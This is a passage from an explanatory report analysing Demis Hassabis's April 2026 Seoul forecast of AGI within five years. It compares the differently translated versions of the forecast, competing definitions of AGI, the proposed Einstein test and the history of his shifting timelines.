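# Demis Hassabis's Seoul forecast: AGI within five years, with ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution

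## What Hassabis said in Seoul on 27 April 2026

On 27 April 2026 Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, signed an agreement with South Korea's science ministry and predicted that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive within five years. He defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind. He also said that the change AI brings would be ten times greater than the Industrial Revolution, and ten times faster. In this report, "the Seoul forecast" means both predictions, and "the ten-times claim" means the second.

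Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. DeepMind's main product today is Gemini, Google's family of AI models. An AI model is a computer program that has learned its behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer, as older software did. A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time. An agent is an AI system that carries out a multi-step task by itself, using tools such as a browser or a code editor.

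When Hassabis made the forecast in April, he ran Google DeepMind, one of the few organisations trying to build AGI. He knew more than most forecasters about the state of the work and had more reason than most to sound confident about it. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reports that on 5 August 2026 he became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet, while Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations.

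### The match of 2016

The signing took place at the Four Seasons Hotel in Seoul, where DeepMind's program AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, by four games to one in March 2016. In Go, two players place stones on a board to surround territory. The game has about 10^170 possible positions, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so no computer can search them all. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, an essay for the match's tenth anniversary, describes how AlphaGo avoided having to. The program first learned plausible moves from human games. It then played hundreds of thousands of games against itself, and training reinforced the winning strategies. During a match, it searched only the most promising lines of play.

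In the second game, AlphaGo's 37th move looked like a mistake to professional commentators. About a hundred moves later, the stone turned out to be in exactly the right place to help AlphaGo. Hassabis still cites "move 37" as the moment when a machine went beyond copying people, and he links it to AlphaFold, the DeepMind system that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. He and his colleague John Jumper received a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold.

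Hassabis estimates that more than 200 million people watched the match. It made him a household name in Korea, where President Lee Jae Myung told him in April that Lee Sedol's defeat had shocked the whole nation.

### The president's office, then the hotel

Hassabis's first meeting of the day was with President Lee. They met at 3 p.m. at Cheong Wa Dae, the presidential office, which some English-language reports call the Blue House, according to Lee Sung Jun in *President Lee meets with CEO Hassabis of Google Deep Mind in Seoul*. Hassabis brought a Go board that he and Lee Sedol had signed.

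In the opening minutes, which newspapers quoted directly, the president said that he often used Gemini and had heard that it sometimes did things nobody had told it to do. He asked whether this was a bug. Hassabis answered that a model can go off in a slightly different direction when its instructions are imprecise, and that developers must build in guardrails. He added that as AI grew more powerful, autonomous agents would emerge and the era of AGI would eventually come. In the exchange as Asia Business Daily's *President Lee* reports it, he gave no date for AGI.

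The five-year timeline comes from what officials said afterwards. Kim Yong-beom, the president's chief of staff for policy, briefed reporters on the rest of the conversation, which also covered jobs and basic income. By Kim's account, Hassabis predicted that AGI able to perform all human cognitive tasks would arrive "within the next five years, possibly by 2030", and that it would change society more than the Industrial Revolution had, and much faster. Lee Sung Jun adds that the president had asked Hassabis when AGI would come. Kim's account, as carried by Asia Business Daily, doesn't mention a tenfold impact.

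Later that afternoon Hassabis went to the Four Seasons to sign a memorandum of understanding, a statement of intended cooperation that normally isn't legally binding. The other signatory was Bae Kyung-hoon, the deputy prime minister and minister of science and ICT, who had also attended the meeting with the president. Hassabis made the forecast in a short speech at the ceremony, after recalling the match and calling it the signal flare for the dawn of AI. Asia Business Daily's *CEO Hassabis* quotes him in English as saying that "the era of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) will arrive within five years." He expected its impact to be ten times greater than that of previous industrial revolutions, and its pace ten times faster. If people managed the challenges of the transition successfully, he said, a golden age of scientific advancement could follow.

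In his reported reply, Bae talked about a new national centre for AI in science and, according to Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Science and ICT and Google DeepMind Join Forces for "K-Moonshot"*, about the inroads Anthropic's Mythos model was making into hacking and security. The reported reply did not address Hassabis's date for AGI or his factor of ten.

Hassabis stayed two more days. Miami Herald's *Google DeepMind CEO meets South Korean business leaders* reports that he met the heads of Samsung Electronics, SK, Hyundai Motor and LG on 28 April. On 29 April he appeared at a Google event at the Westin Josun hotel, where he gave Lee Sedol a plaque and played a commemorative game against the Go professional Shin Jin-seo. He repeated the ten-times claim there, and Financial News' *Korea Has the Potential to Become a Global Hub* (2026) reports that he again said he expected AGI within the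 next five years.

### How the wordings differ

Korean reporters and officials translated Hassabis's English into Korean, and most of the English quotations in circulation are translations back from the Korean. The best check on them is what he said in English on the 20VC podcast about two weeks earlier, which The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions* quotes. Financial News' *Hassabis* (2026) and DigitalToday's *Government joins hands with Google DeepMind to step up K-Moonshot* differ from Asia Business Daily's account on the date of the signing.

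| Occasion | Reported by | When AGI arrives | Size and speed of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20VC podcast, earlier in April | The Decoder, from his English | "very good chance of it being within the next 5 years" | "10 times the industrial revolution at 10 times the speed" |
| Meeting with the president, 27 April | Asia Business Daily, from Kim's briefing | "within the next five years, possibly by 2030" | greater and much faster than the Industrial Revolution |
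| Same | Asia Business Daily, second English version | "within the next five years, or as early as 2030" | as above |
| Same | Lee Sung Jun | within the next five years, "specifically by 2030" | far greater and much faster than the Industrial Revolution |
| Signing, 27 April | Asia Business Daily | "within five years" | ten times greater than "previous industrial revolutions", ten times faster |
| Same | DigitalToday | "in 5 years" | not reported |
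| Same | Financial News | "brought forward by five years" | ten times greater than the Industrial Revolution, ten times faster |
| Google event, 29 April | Financial News | within the next five years | "10 times more powerful and 10 times faster" |

The phrase "brought forward by five years" is almost certainly a mistranslation. Read literally, it means that Hassabis had just cut five years off his estimate. That would have been major news, but no other outlet reported it, and the same article's headline has "within five years". On the podcast, he had instead said that his co-founder Shane Legg predicted in 2010 that AGI would take twenty years, and that "we're pretty much on track". A common Korean way of saying that an event is five years away translates word for word as something like "has come up to five years ahead", which could easily be mistaken for a change of date.

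The 2030 variants are harder to dismiss, and the differences between them matter more. Five years from the speech is late April 2031. "Possibly by 2030" keeps that outer limit and mentions an earlier date as a chance. "Specifically by 2030" makes the earlier date the deadline, which shortens the forecast by about four months if it means the end of 2030 and about sixteen if it means the start. All three versions go back to one conversation behind closed doors. It isn't clear that Lee Sung Jun is a second witness to it, since his article repeats, nearly word for word, Kim's remarks about why the leaders of the AI industry keep coming to Korea. Every account except the garbled one supports five years, but the year 2030 rests on the president's office's account of what Hassabis said.

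Small errors elsewhere in these reports suggest that their exact wording may not be reliable. Asia Business Daily's longer report of the signing, which carries a notice that it was produced with the help of AI translation, gives the minister's name in three different forms. The same newspaper gives three English versions of one remark Hassabis made to the president about the AlphaGo match: "an important match", "an important match to win" and "an important match that we won". In Lee Sung Jun's article, Hassabis calls on Korea, the United States and Singapore to work together on AI safety. *Google to open AI campus in Korea* (Yi, 2026) instead lists Korea, the United Kingdom and Singapore, which makes more sense because Hassabis had just named rivalry between the United States and China as the obstacle to international rules.

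The flat "will arrive" reported from the signing may have lost a hedge in translation, which is the most serious loss for a forecast. This seems to have happened to a remark he made on 29 April, which is available both in his own English and by way of Korean. The Korea Times' *DeepMind chief reunites with legendary Go player 10 years after historic match* (2026) quotes him as saying, of the next one or two decades, "I think we could maybe even like solve all diseases". Son (2026), reporting the same event for DigitalToday, has him saying that AI would conquer all diseases within that time, without the "I think", "could" or "maybe even". The "very good chance" he gave on the podcast is the safer reading of how sure he is about AGI within five years. Unlike "will arrive", it leaves a fair chance of no AGI by 2031.

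The ten-times claim is better documented, because he often makes it in English. He told the podcast that he "sometimes" quantifies AGI this way, and in a June talk at the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) he again spoke of ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution, ten times faster. So the plural "previous industrial revolutions" in some reports probably also comes from translation, since Korean nouns need no plural ending. He means the Industrial Revolution that began in Britain in the eighteenth century.

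It is unclear whether the tenfold claim is about AGI or AI in general. In the podcast, the subject of the sentence is AGI. At the signing, it is "the changes brought about by AI", but Asia Business Daily printed those words in brackets, which suggests that the newspaper supplied them. If the claim is about AI in general, the tenfold change could already be under way, whereas if it is about AGI, nothing that happens before AGI arrives can count for or against it.

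The forecast was a spoken opinion, and neither Hassabis nor Google DeepMind put it in writing that week. *Announcing our partnership with the Republic of Korea* (2026), which the company published on the day of the signing, covers research, training and safety and does not mention AGI. Hassabis posted on X on 29 April about his "thoughtful exchange" with the president on AI safety and science, but gave no date for AGI. The ministry's agreement does not depend on the forecast.

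### Four claims and a condition

Taken apart, the forecast contains four claims, and each can turn out right or wrong without the others.

The first is about what was predicted. Kim's phrase, "all human cognitive tasks", sets a much higher bar than doing most office work well. Son noted that Google DeepMind offered no concrete definition of AGI at the event on 29 April. Without one, two people could look at the same machine in 2031 and disagree about whether the forecast had come true.

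Once the definition of AGI is settled, the date is the easiest part of the forecast to check. It is also the part that has changed most since he made it. Later in 2026, Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years, according to *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026).

In Seoul, Hassabis did not say what "ten times the Industrial Revolution" would be measured in. It could refer to income, output, the number of lives changed, or something no statistician records.

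He has been more definite about speed. On the podcast he described ten times faster as "unfolding over a decade instead of a century". This is a claim about how quickly factories, hospitals and governments change once the technology exists, not how quickly a laboratory can build it. AGI could arrive on time and the economy could still take forty years to absorb it. Large changes could also come from systems that fall well short of AGI.

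At the signing, Hassabis said that a golden age could come if people managed the challenges of the transition well. That condition is the part of the speech that reports most easily drop. According to Lee Sung Jun, Hassabis told the president that humanity is already entering a new golden age of scientific discovery, and Hassabis's own anniversary essay in March used much the same phrase without the condition. He applied the condition only to the golden age, and said that AGI would arrive and the upheaval would follow whether or not anyone handled it well.

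## What he means by AGI and how its arrival could be recognised

In February 2026, ten weeks before the Seoul speech, Varun Mayya moderated a public conversation with Hassabis at the Indian Institute of Science. Mayya said his own idea of AGI moved every time a better model came out, and asked what capability would make Hassabis say that AGI was here. Hassabis replied that his definition, a system with all the cognitive capabilities humans have, had never changed in the 20 to 30 years he had worked on the problem, according to the institute's transcript, *Fireside Chat* (2026). His essay on regulation, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, uses nearly the same words. In an interview at Davos he added "And I mean all", according to heise's *Google DeepMind CEO*.

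He uses this standard because the human brain is the only known example of general intelligence, and so the only proof that it is possible. He studied neuroscience partly to understand the brain better. His reasoning seems to be that nobody knows which of the brain's abilities make it general, so a machine that lacks some of them may lack something essential. This is a good argument that AGI can exist, but a weaker one for requiring a machine to match every human ability, since birds prove that flight is possible and aeroplanes fly without doing everything birds can.

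The definition also doesn't specify which humans he has in mind, but he told the Bangalore audience that the system would have to do everything people can do "with this brain architecture". AGI would therefore have to match anything any human brain has managed, a test no single person would pass. He distinguishes AGI from superintelligence, which in heise's account could do things no human can, such as think in 14 dimensions. But a machine with Einstein's ability in physics and Mozart's in music would already be well beyond anyone alive, so "human-level AI", a common paraphrase of AGI, understates what he is predicting.

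### Consistency, a new Go and new hypotheses

His most direct test for AGI is consistency. In an interview, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis* (Kantrowitz, 2025), he said that an AGI should show "pretty consistent, robust behavior across the board for all cognitive tasks". A year later in Bangalore, he complained that AI systems could win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and still fail relatively simple problems phrased in a certain way, which he calls jagged intelligence.

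Consistency follows from the definition, because a system that has all the capabilities can't have a gap in any of them. As a test, consistency works much better for ruling a system out than for confirming that it is AGI. A critic needs to find only one kind of thinking that people manage and the machine doesn't, while a supporter would have to check every cognitive task and could at most report a long search that found no gaps.

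The other tests are about creativity. In the 2025 interview he pointed out that AI could play Go at world-champion level and asked whether a system could invent Go. In the talk published by the Stanford Graduate School of Business, he said AlphaGo's new strategies were the sign of novelty he had been waiting for before turning to science, but that there are higher levels of creativity. AlphaGo worked within rules that people had written, and every game ended with a winner, so the program always had a result to learn from. Someone inventing a game has no such result, and players might take decades to decide whether a new game was as good as Go, so this is a poor test for settling a forecast.

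He also wants a system to form its own scientific hypotheses instead of only proving existing ones. This distinction matters more than it did in 2025, because AI has become very good at solving problems that mathematicians had already posed. Hassabis wants it to take the earlier step of choosing a question worth asking. In Bangalore he called this ability taste, and said that it separates great scientists from good ones and is probably the hardest thing in science for a machine to mimic. Success would also be hard to judge, because a program can produce thousands of conjectures and scientists may need years to find out which of them mattered.

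### The Einstein test

The Einstein test avoids this problem by using a discovery whose worth nobody disputes. In January 2025 Hassabis had asked only whether a system could come up with relativity from the information Einstein had. In Bangalore he was more specific. He proposed training a system with a knowledge cut-off of "say 1911" and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as Einstein did in 1915. (The institute's transcript has "1950" instead of 1915, plainly a slip.) He called this a true test of a full AGI system and thought such a system was still a few years away.

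Accounts of this test vary. The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* has the right years but places the remark at the India AI Impact Summit. But the test does not appear in Digital Watch's *Keynote-Demis Hassabis* (2026), a transcript of his speech there two days after the Bangalore talk. In *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, written for the Chinese outlet QbitAI, 程 (2026) moves the cut-off to 1901 and makes the target Einstein's 1905 papers, including special relativity.

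A system with a 1911 knowledge cut-off would start with most of the pieces of general relativity. By then physicists had special relativity and Einstein's 1907 idea that, within a small enough region, gravity and acceleration have the same effects. Mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces. Astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit drifts by about 43 seconds of arc per century more than Newton's theory predicts, and couldn't explain it. In 1911 Einstein calculated how far the Sun's gravity bends starlight, and got half the correct figure. The system would still have to find the central idea, that gravity is the curvature of space and time, and the equations that connect the curvature to matter.

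*LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) gives a reason for choosing this discovery. Zahavy works at Google DeepMind and published the paper three weeks before the Bangalore talk. The paper separates three kinds of reasoning: induction, which finds patterns in data; deduction, which works out what follows from given premises; and abduction, which comes up with a new explanation. Zahavy argues that AI has mastered induction, is rapidly mastering deduction and has no mechanism for abduction. He uses general relativity as his case study because Einstein had so little data to go on that a machine that is only very good at finding patterns should fail to discover it.

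Hassabis has not specified what would count as passing the test. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) suggests giving the system only observations from before relativity, plus consistency constraints, and judging whether it invents principles similar to Einstein's. It mentions a recent attempt at the test, called Machina Mirabilis. Judges would have a lot of discretion over what counts as similar. Physicists could reduce that discretion by requiring equations that yield the extra 43 arcseconds per century in the precession of Mercury's orbit and twice the bending of starlight that Einstein calculated in 1911.

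The test would be spoiled if later knowledge leaked into the training data, and such leaks are hard to prevent. A scanned book from 1905 may carry an introduction from 1960, or a library may have recorded the wrong date. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) introduces TypewriterLM, a language model trained on historical text, and checks for leaks with questions about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. If the model correctly answers a question about an event after its cut-off, later text has probably got into the training data.

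If the model can't answer questions about events after its cut-off, that proves much less. A weak model may also fail to recall events from before its cut-off, so its ignorance of later ones could be due to weakness. The paper acknowledges that its checks cannot rule out leakage. Questions about historical events could also miss the leak that matters most here, because a single sentence about gravity bending space would give away the central idea without helping the model name any later event.

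Testers can also give the answer away, because they choose the prompt and already know the discovery the system is supposed to make. If they ask it to reconcile gravity with special relativity, they have supplied the question, and Hassabis says that finding the right question is the hard part.

A more basic limitation is that nobody can give the Einstein test to existing frontier models, because they were all trained on text about general relativity. Someone would have to train a new system only on text written before the theory, and there is far less of that than of modern text. If the system failed, a lack of training data might be the only reason. Success would be astonishing, but it would show what a method of building AI can do and would not directly settle whether a particular product is AGI.

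*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* describes an alternative test in which a system must discover the hidden laws of an artificial world, so historical knowledge can't give away the answers. It also warns that a system might rediscover old theories and still find nothing comparable in today's physics, because the remaining theories may be too complex or too hard to test.

Under Hassabis's definition, an AGI would have to pass the general relativity test, because a human brain has derived the theory. Passing wouldn't be enough, though, because a system could do so and still be unable to remember what a colleague told it the day before.

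### How others define AGI

OpenAI's charter, a statement of principles from the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI as "autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", as quoted by the Australian magazine Information Age. This definition is based on paid work rather than mental abilities, so testing for AGI would mean comparing AI with paid workers, job by job. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objected in the same article that economic value depends on wages, regulation and what societies choose to reward. A change in any of these could affect how close AI is to meeting the definition, even if the technology stayed the same.

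Researchers at Hassabis's own laboratory have proposed a scale called "Levels of AGI". Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, explains that it compares a system with people skilled at each task, over a wide range of non-physical tasks that includes planning and self-evaluation. "Competent AGI" beats half of those people, "expert AGI" beats 90 per cent of them, and a system that beats everyone is superintelligent. Their paper, including its 2025 update, puts existing models at a lower level, "emerging AGI". On this scale, some form of AGI had therefore arrived before Hassabis spoke in Seoul. He evidently doesn't use the word that way, since he forecast AGI as a future event.

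*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the most precise alternative. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It takes its ten abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built from more than a century of test results. Each ability is worth 10 points, and only a score of 100 counts as AGI. The paper adapts the kind of tests psychologists give to people and leaves out physical skills.

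GPT-4, OpenAI's model of 2023, scored 27. GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57, with full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing. It lost its 43 points as follows:

| Ability | Points GPT-5 lost, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Long-term memory storage | 10 |
| Speed | 7 |
| Working memory | 6 |
| Retrieving stored knowledge accurately and fluently | 6 |
| Visual processing | 6 |
| Auditory processing | 4 |
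| On-the-spot reasoning | 3 |
| General knowledge | 1 |
| Reading and writing | 0 |
| Mathematics | 0 |

The zero score for memory storage came from everyday tasks, such as recalling the name of someone the system "met" yesterday or following a correction a user made earlier in the week. The equal weights don't affect whether a system counts as AGI, because that requires full marks in every category. They do affect the total score, and one could argue that a system unable to learn anything lasting should lose more than a tenth of the marks.

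This bar is lower than Hassabis's in one important respect. Hendrycks and colleagues measure what well-educated people can commonly do, explicitly not the combined skills of all of them, so a system could meet the bar without being able to discover general relativity. They also warn that their score doesn't directly predict automation or economic effects, so a score of 100 would not by itself confirm the ten-times claim. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares families of AGI definitions, finds a gap in their definition too, because it doesn't state whether a system may wait for a person to prompt it at each step or has to act by itself.

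### OpenAI's "AGI era"

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era." Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reports that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. He expected that in a couple of years people would date the creation of AGI to about the time of Astra's release, and perhaps to Astra itself. Siegler, in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes him calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". Android Authority notes that the company itself made no official claim.

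Three days later Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, posted that "AGI has arrived". The psychologist Gary Marcus, a co-author of the Hendrycks definition, replied that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. 程 reports that Huang also said in a podcast that AGI was here now, but that thousands of agents had zero chance of building a trillion-dollar Nvidia on their own.

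Brockman's best evidence was ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark the ARC Prize Foundation uses to compare AI with people. The foundation lists the GPT-6 family at 99.95 per cent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, under the same date, at 35. But it said of Astra that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age that the benchmark measures fluid intelligence and adaptive efficiency, which are only a part of human intelligence. He was confident that someone would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't.

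Everyone in this argument has something at stake. Walsh observed that OpenAI needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money, and Nvidia sells the chips. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" and said that declaring it would have no significance. Hassabis also has a stake, because agreeing with Brockman would mean conceding that a rival had reached AGI first. In October he still put AGI two to three years away, so Astra is not AGI by his own definition.

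### Judging GPT-6 Astra

Brockman and Hassabis were talking about the same generation of machines, and whether those machines count as AGI depends on the definition one uses.

| Definition | What Astra would have to do | Has AGI arrived? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Outperform people at most economically valuable work | Arguable for computer work, no for all work |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Score full marks on all ten abilities | Not shown, and impossible without lasting memory |
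| Hassabis | Show every cognitive capability humans have | No |

To argue that Astra meets the charter's standard, OpenAI can point to a good deal of office work. Astra operates software directly, and OpenAI says it can lay out a circuit board, build a 3D city scene and fill in a draft tax return. Brockman said it often completes spreadsheets and forms at superhuman speed. If "work" means what people do at a computer, someone could reasonably say that Astra meets the standard. But these examples show only that Astra can do the tasks, and the charter requires it to do most of them better than people do. Fried cautions that it remains to be seen how well Astra performs in the real world without critical errors. If the charter covers all paid work, Astra doesn't meet the standard, because much of that work consists of lifting, cooking, building and nursing.

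Under the second definition, no model after GPT-5 has a published score, but GPT-5's results show that Brockman's evidence would add little to the total. Fluid intelligence, which Walsh says ARC-AGI-3 measures, is roughly what Hendrycks and colleagues call on-the-spot reasoning, and GPT-5 already had 7 of the 10 points for that ability. A perfect result would raise its total from 57 to 60 out of 100. Astra has surely improved on other abilities too, but if it still stored nothing in long-term memory, full marks on the other nine would leave it at 90.

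Hassabis's definition gives the firmest no, and it needs the least evidence. One of Walsh's eight-year-old tasks would be enough.

### Could he ever be wrong?

A sceptic might say that a definition like this protects the person who uses it from being proved wrong. The standard is extremely high and nobody has written down how to measure it, so in 2031 Hassabis could call the best machine of the day AGI or not, whichever suited him.

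Half of this objection fails because Hassabis said AGI would arrive within five years. A high bar for AGI protects a forecaster who gives no date, because he can always answer "not yet". If Hassabis answers "not yet" on 28 April 2031, he concedes that his forecast failed, and a higher bar makes that failure more likely.

The Einstein test's main weakness is its loose definition. Hassabis has never said who should run it, or whether a system that hadn't taken it could still count as AGI, so he has room to relax the standard as the deadline approaches. The best reason to think he won't is his record so far. His wording has barely changed since at least January 2025, and he has named a discovery and a cut-off year that others can hold him to. In 2026 he also rejected Brockman's claim, although accepting it would have let him declare the Seoul forecast right more than four years early. But accepting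 it would also have meant giving OpenAI credit, so his refusal is weaker evidence of his consistency than it looks.

His critics can also change what counts as AGI. Forrester accuses Marcus of helping to write one definition and then shifting the debate to ten requirements from a bet, several of which look more like superintelligence. A sceptic who raises the requirements like this cannot be proved wrong, just like a forecaster who keeps lowering them.

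Hassabis's statements so far would still give judges in 2031 much of what they need to decide whether AGI has arrived. The forecast will have failed if outsiders can easily find kinds of thinking that ordinary adults can do and the best AI system can't, whatever any company announces. To call it a success, judges would need a long, hostile search that found no such gaps, full marks on something like the Hendrycks tests, and a discovery on the scale of general relativity, either a new one or an old one reproduced under strict checks that the answer hadn't leaked into the system's training data. The hardest case would be a system that matched a well-educated adult in everything but had never had an idea as good as Einstein's. Many people would call that AGI, but it would not meet the standard Hassabis set in Bangalore.

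How much a miss should count against him also depends on how sure he was. On the podcast he gave AGI a "very good chance" of arriving within five years, without a number. If he meant 75 per cent, he allowed a one-in-four chance of being wrong, so a single miss wouldn't show that his judgement was bad. It would still count against him, because a forecaster who gave AGI a 25 per cent chance would have rated a miss three times as likely as he did.

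## How his date has moved and how it compares with other forecasts

Hassabis had been predicting when AGI would arrive for years before he spoke in Seoul, and he has since moved his date earlier. Listeners can safely ignore a forecast date that gets a year later every year, but one that has stayed the same for many years deserves more attention.

### The twenty-year plan of 2010

In April 2026 Harry Stebbings, who hosts the 20VC podcast, asked Hassabis whether AGI was closer than he had expected. "Not really," he answered, according to the transcript in Versolexis' *Demis Hassabis*. He cited the forecast he and Shane Legg made when they started DeepMind in 2010, that AGI would take 20 years, which gives 2030. They had extrapolated from the growth of computing power and improvements in algorithms. Legg had also written blog posts about when AGI would come, which Hassabis said are still online.

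*Another Prediction for Human-Level AI* (Al Fin, 2009) recorded Legg's forecast in December 2009, the year before DeepMind began. Legg gave a 90 per cent chance that human-level AI would come between 2018 and 2036. His distribution was lopsided, with 2025 as the most likely year and 2028 as the average. Counted from 2010, that is 15 to 18 years, not 20. AGI in 2030 would therefore be a little later than Legg expected, but still well inside his range.

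Hassabis's remark that they are "pretty much on track" is weaker evidence than it sounds. He was comparing a 2010 forecast with his own 2026 forecast, and AGI hasn't arrived to confirm either. Legg's range also spanned 18 years, which made it hard to get wrong. People remember this forecast because DeepMind succeeded. Other founders presumably made forecasts too, but people rarely check those made by founders whose companies failed.

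Still, the old posts show that the two founders already expected AGI around 2030 at a time when, as Hassabis remembers it, almost nobody was working on AI and most people thought it was a dead end. So he had that date in mind before investors became interested in it.

### His forecasts since 2023

At a Wall Street Journal conference in May 2023, Hassabis made two separate predictions. Bove (2023), in *CEO of Google's DeepMind says we could be 'just a few years'*, quotes him as expecting "very capable, very general systems in the next few years", and as saying that human-level AI could be a few years away, "maybe within a decade". The first prediction has come true on any ordinary reading, since one model can now write software, draft a tax return and discuss a novel, but it was so vague that it could hardly have failed.

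In January 2025, Hassabis told Kantrowitz that AGI was three to five years away. In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AGI and AI in the Military* (Perrigo, 2025), an interview that TIME published exactly a year before the Seoul speech, he said it was five to ten years away. He also told WIRED that year that there was about a 50 per cent chance of AGI in the next five to ten years.

Hassabis debated Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, at Davos in January 2026. The moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of The Economist, reminded him that the year before he had given AGI a 50 per cent chance of arriving by the end of the decade, according to the World Economic Forum's transcript.

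Hassabis spoke at Stanford in May, in the week of Google's developer conference, and McDowell (2026) published the talk on 18 June. The automatic transcript has him expecting AGI in "20, 30 plus or minus a year", but he evidently said "2030 plus or minus a year", as Business Chief's *AGI Could Be Ready by 2030, Says Google DeepMind CEO* has it. 澎湃新闻's Chinese report *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026) turns this into three to five years, with an error of no more than one year. The week after the talk, he gave much the same date to Axios, in *DeepMind CEO: AI agents are a "practice run" for AGI*.

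His latest forecast comes from an interview with Ben Cohen of the Wall Street Journal in October, which InternetUA's *«Це вже скоро»: глава Google DeepMind змінив прогноз щодо появи загального ШІ* (2026) and Kanchwala both report. Counted from the month in which he spoke, his forecasts come out as follows:

| When | Where | What he forecast | In calendar years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | DeepMind's plan, as he recalled it to 20VC | around 20 years | about 2030 |
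| May 2023 | Conference, quoted by Bove | "just a few years, maybe within a decade" | by May 2033 |
| January 2025 | Kantrowitz | "probably three to five years" | January 2028 to January 2030 |
| 2025 | Recalled by the Davos moderator | 50 per cent by the end of the decade | even odds by about the end of 2030 |
| April 2025 | Perrigo | "Maybe we're five to 10 years out" | April 2030 to April 2035 |
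| 2025 | WIRED | about 50 per cent in five to ten years | even odds by some point from 2030 to 2035 |
| January 2026 | Interview at Davos, reported by heise | five to ten years | January 2031 to January 2036 |
| January 2026 | Debate at Davos | "same kind of timeline" as in 2025, and later "five to 10 years" | even odds by about the end of 2030, or 2031 to 2036 |
| April 2026 | 20VC and Seoul | within five years | by April 2031, possibly 2030 |
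| May 2026 | Stanford | 2030, give or take a year | 2029 to 2031 |
| May 2026 | Axios | around 2030, possibly 2029 | 2029 or 2030 |
| July 2026 | Hassabis's essay on regulation | "probably only a few short years away" | no year |
| October 2026 | Wall Street Journal | two to three years | October 2028 to October 2029 |

### A date that went out and came back

"I'm updating nearer and nearer," Hassabis said in October, as quoted by Kanchwala. In January 2026, the middle of his five-to-ten-year range was about July 2033. By October it was about April 2029, more than four years earlier.

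His October forecast was close to the one he gave Kantrowitz in January 2025. The middle of the range he gave Kantrowitz was January 2029, three months earlier than the middle of his October range, and the October range falls entirely within the older one. Between the two forecasts, he had moved the date out by about four years and then moved it back.

The Wall Street Journal compared his October forecast with one of "three to five years" from earlier in 2026. That is a fair paraphrase of what he said at Stanford, but it leaves out the longer timelines he gave in January. There is little to dispute about the exact trajectory, although Kanchwala calls it disputed because outlets cite different earlier figures. Those figures differ mainly because Hassabis gave different dates.

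It is harder to say why he added so many years in the spring of 2025. He mentioned no setback to Perrigo, but he did say that some people expected AGI sooner, that he wouldn't be surprised if they were right, and that "it's like a probability distribution". The window he gave in January 2025 closes in January 2030, and the one he gave in April opens in April 2030. If he thought there was an even chance of AGI by about 2030, he may have been describing the early half of one wide distribution to one interviewer and the late half to another. This explanation isn't perfect, because he told Kantrowitz that AGI was "probably" three to five years away, which should mean a chance of more than half.

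He was just as loose in the Davos debate. When Minton Beddoes reminded him of the 50 per cent chance by the end of the decade, he said he was still on the same kind of timeline. Later he spoke of "my timelines of like five to 10 years away". Counted from January 2026, that range starts in January 2031, after the decade has ended. If he still saw a 50 per cent chance of AGI by the end of the decade, the range left out half of the probability.

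The changes during 2026 look more like a real change of mind. The range he gave in October ends before 2030, and he said he was updating his forecast. At Stanford he said this was because several things he had thought were further out "turned out to be now", especially agents that people could use in their work. Axios reports that he had also become more confident that the industry had found the right technical path.

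The middle of Hassabis's forecast range for AGI stayed close to a fixed date between January 2025 and October 2026. Over those 21 months, the time remaining until that midpoint fell by 18 months, from four years to two and a half. But he also gave a range of "five to ten years" in April 2025 and repeated it nine months later without shortening it.

All of this assumes that he was predicting the same event each time. His definition of AGI has been stable, but at Davos he added that he includes "physical AI, robotics working". A system with every cognitive capability could exist before anyone builds a robot good enough to make use of it. If working robots are part of AGI, the Seoul forecast is harder to meet than Kim's phrase "all human cognitive tasks" suggests.

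### Scoring a forecast without a number

In these statements, he gave only one numerical probability, the 50 per cent he stated in 2025 and stood by in January 2026. In others he said "probably", "maybe" or "a very good chance". The reports of the Seoul speech and the October interview give his dates without a probability.

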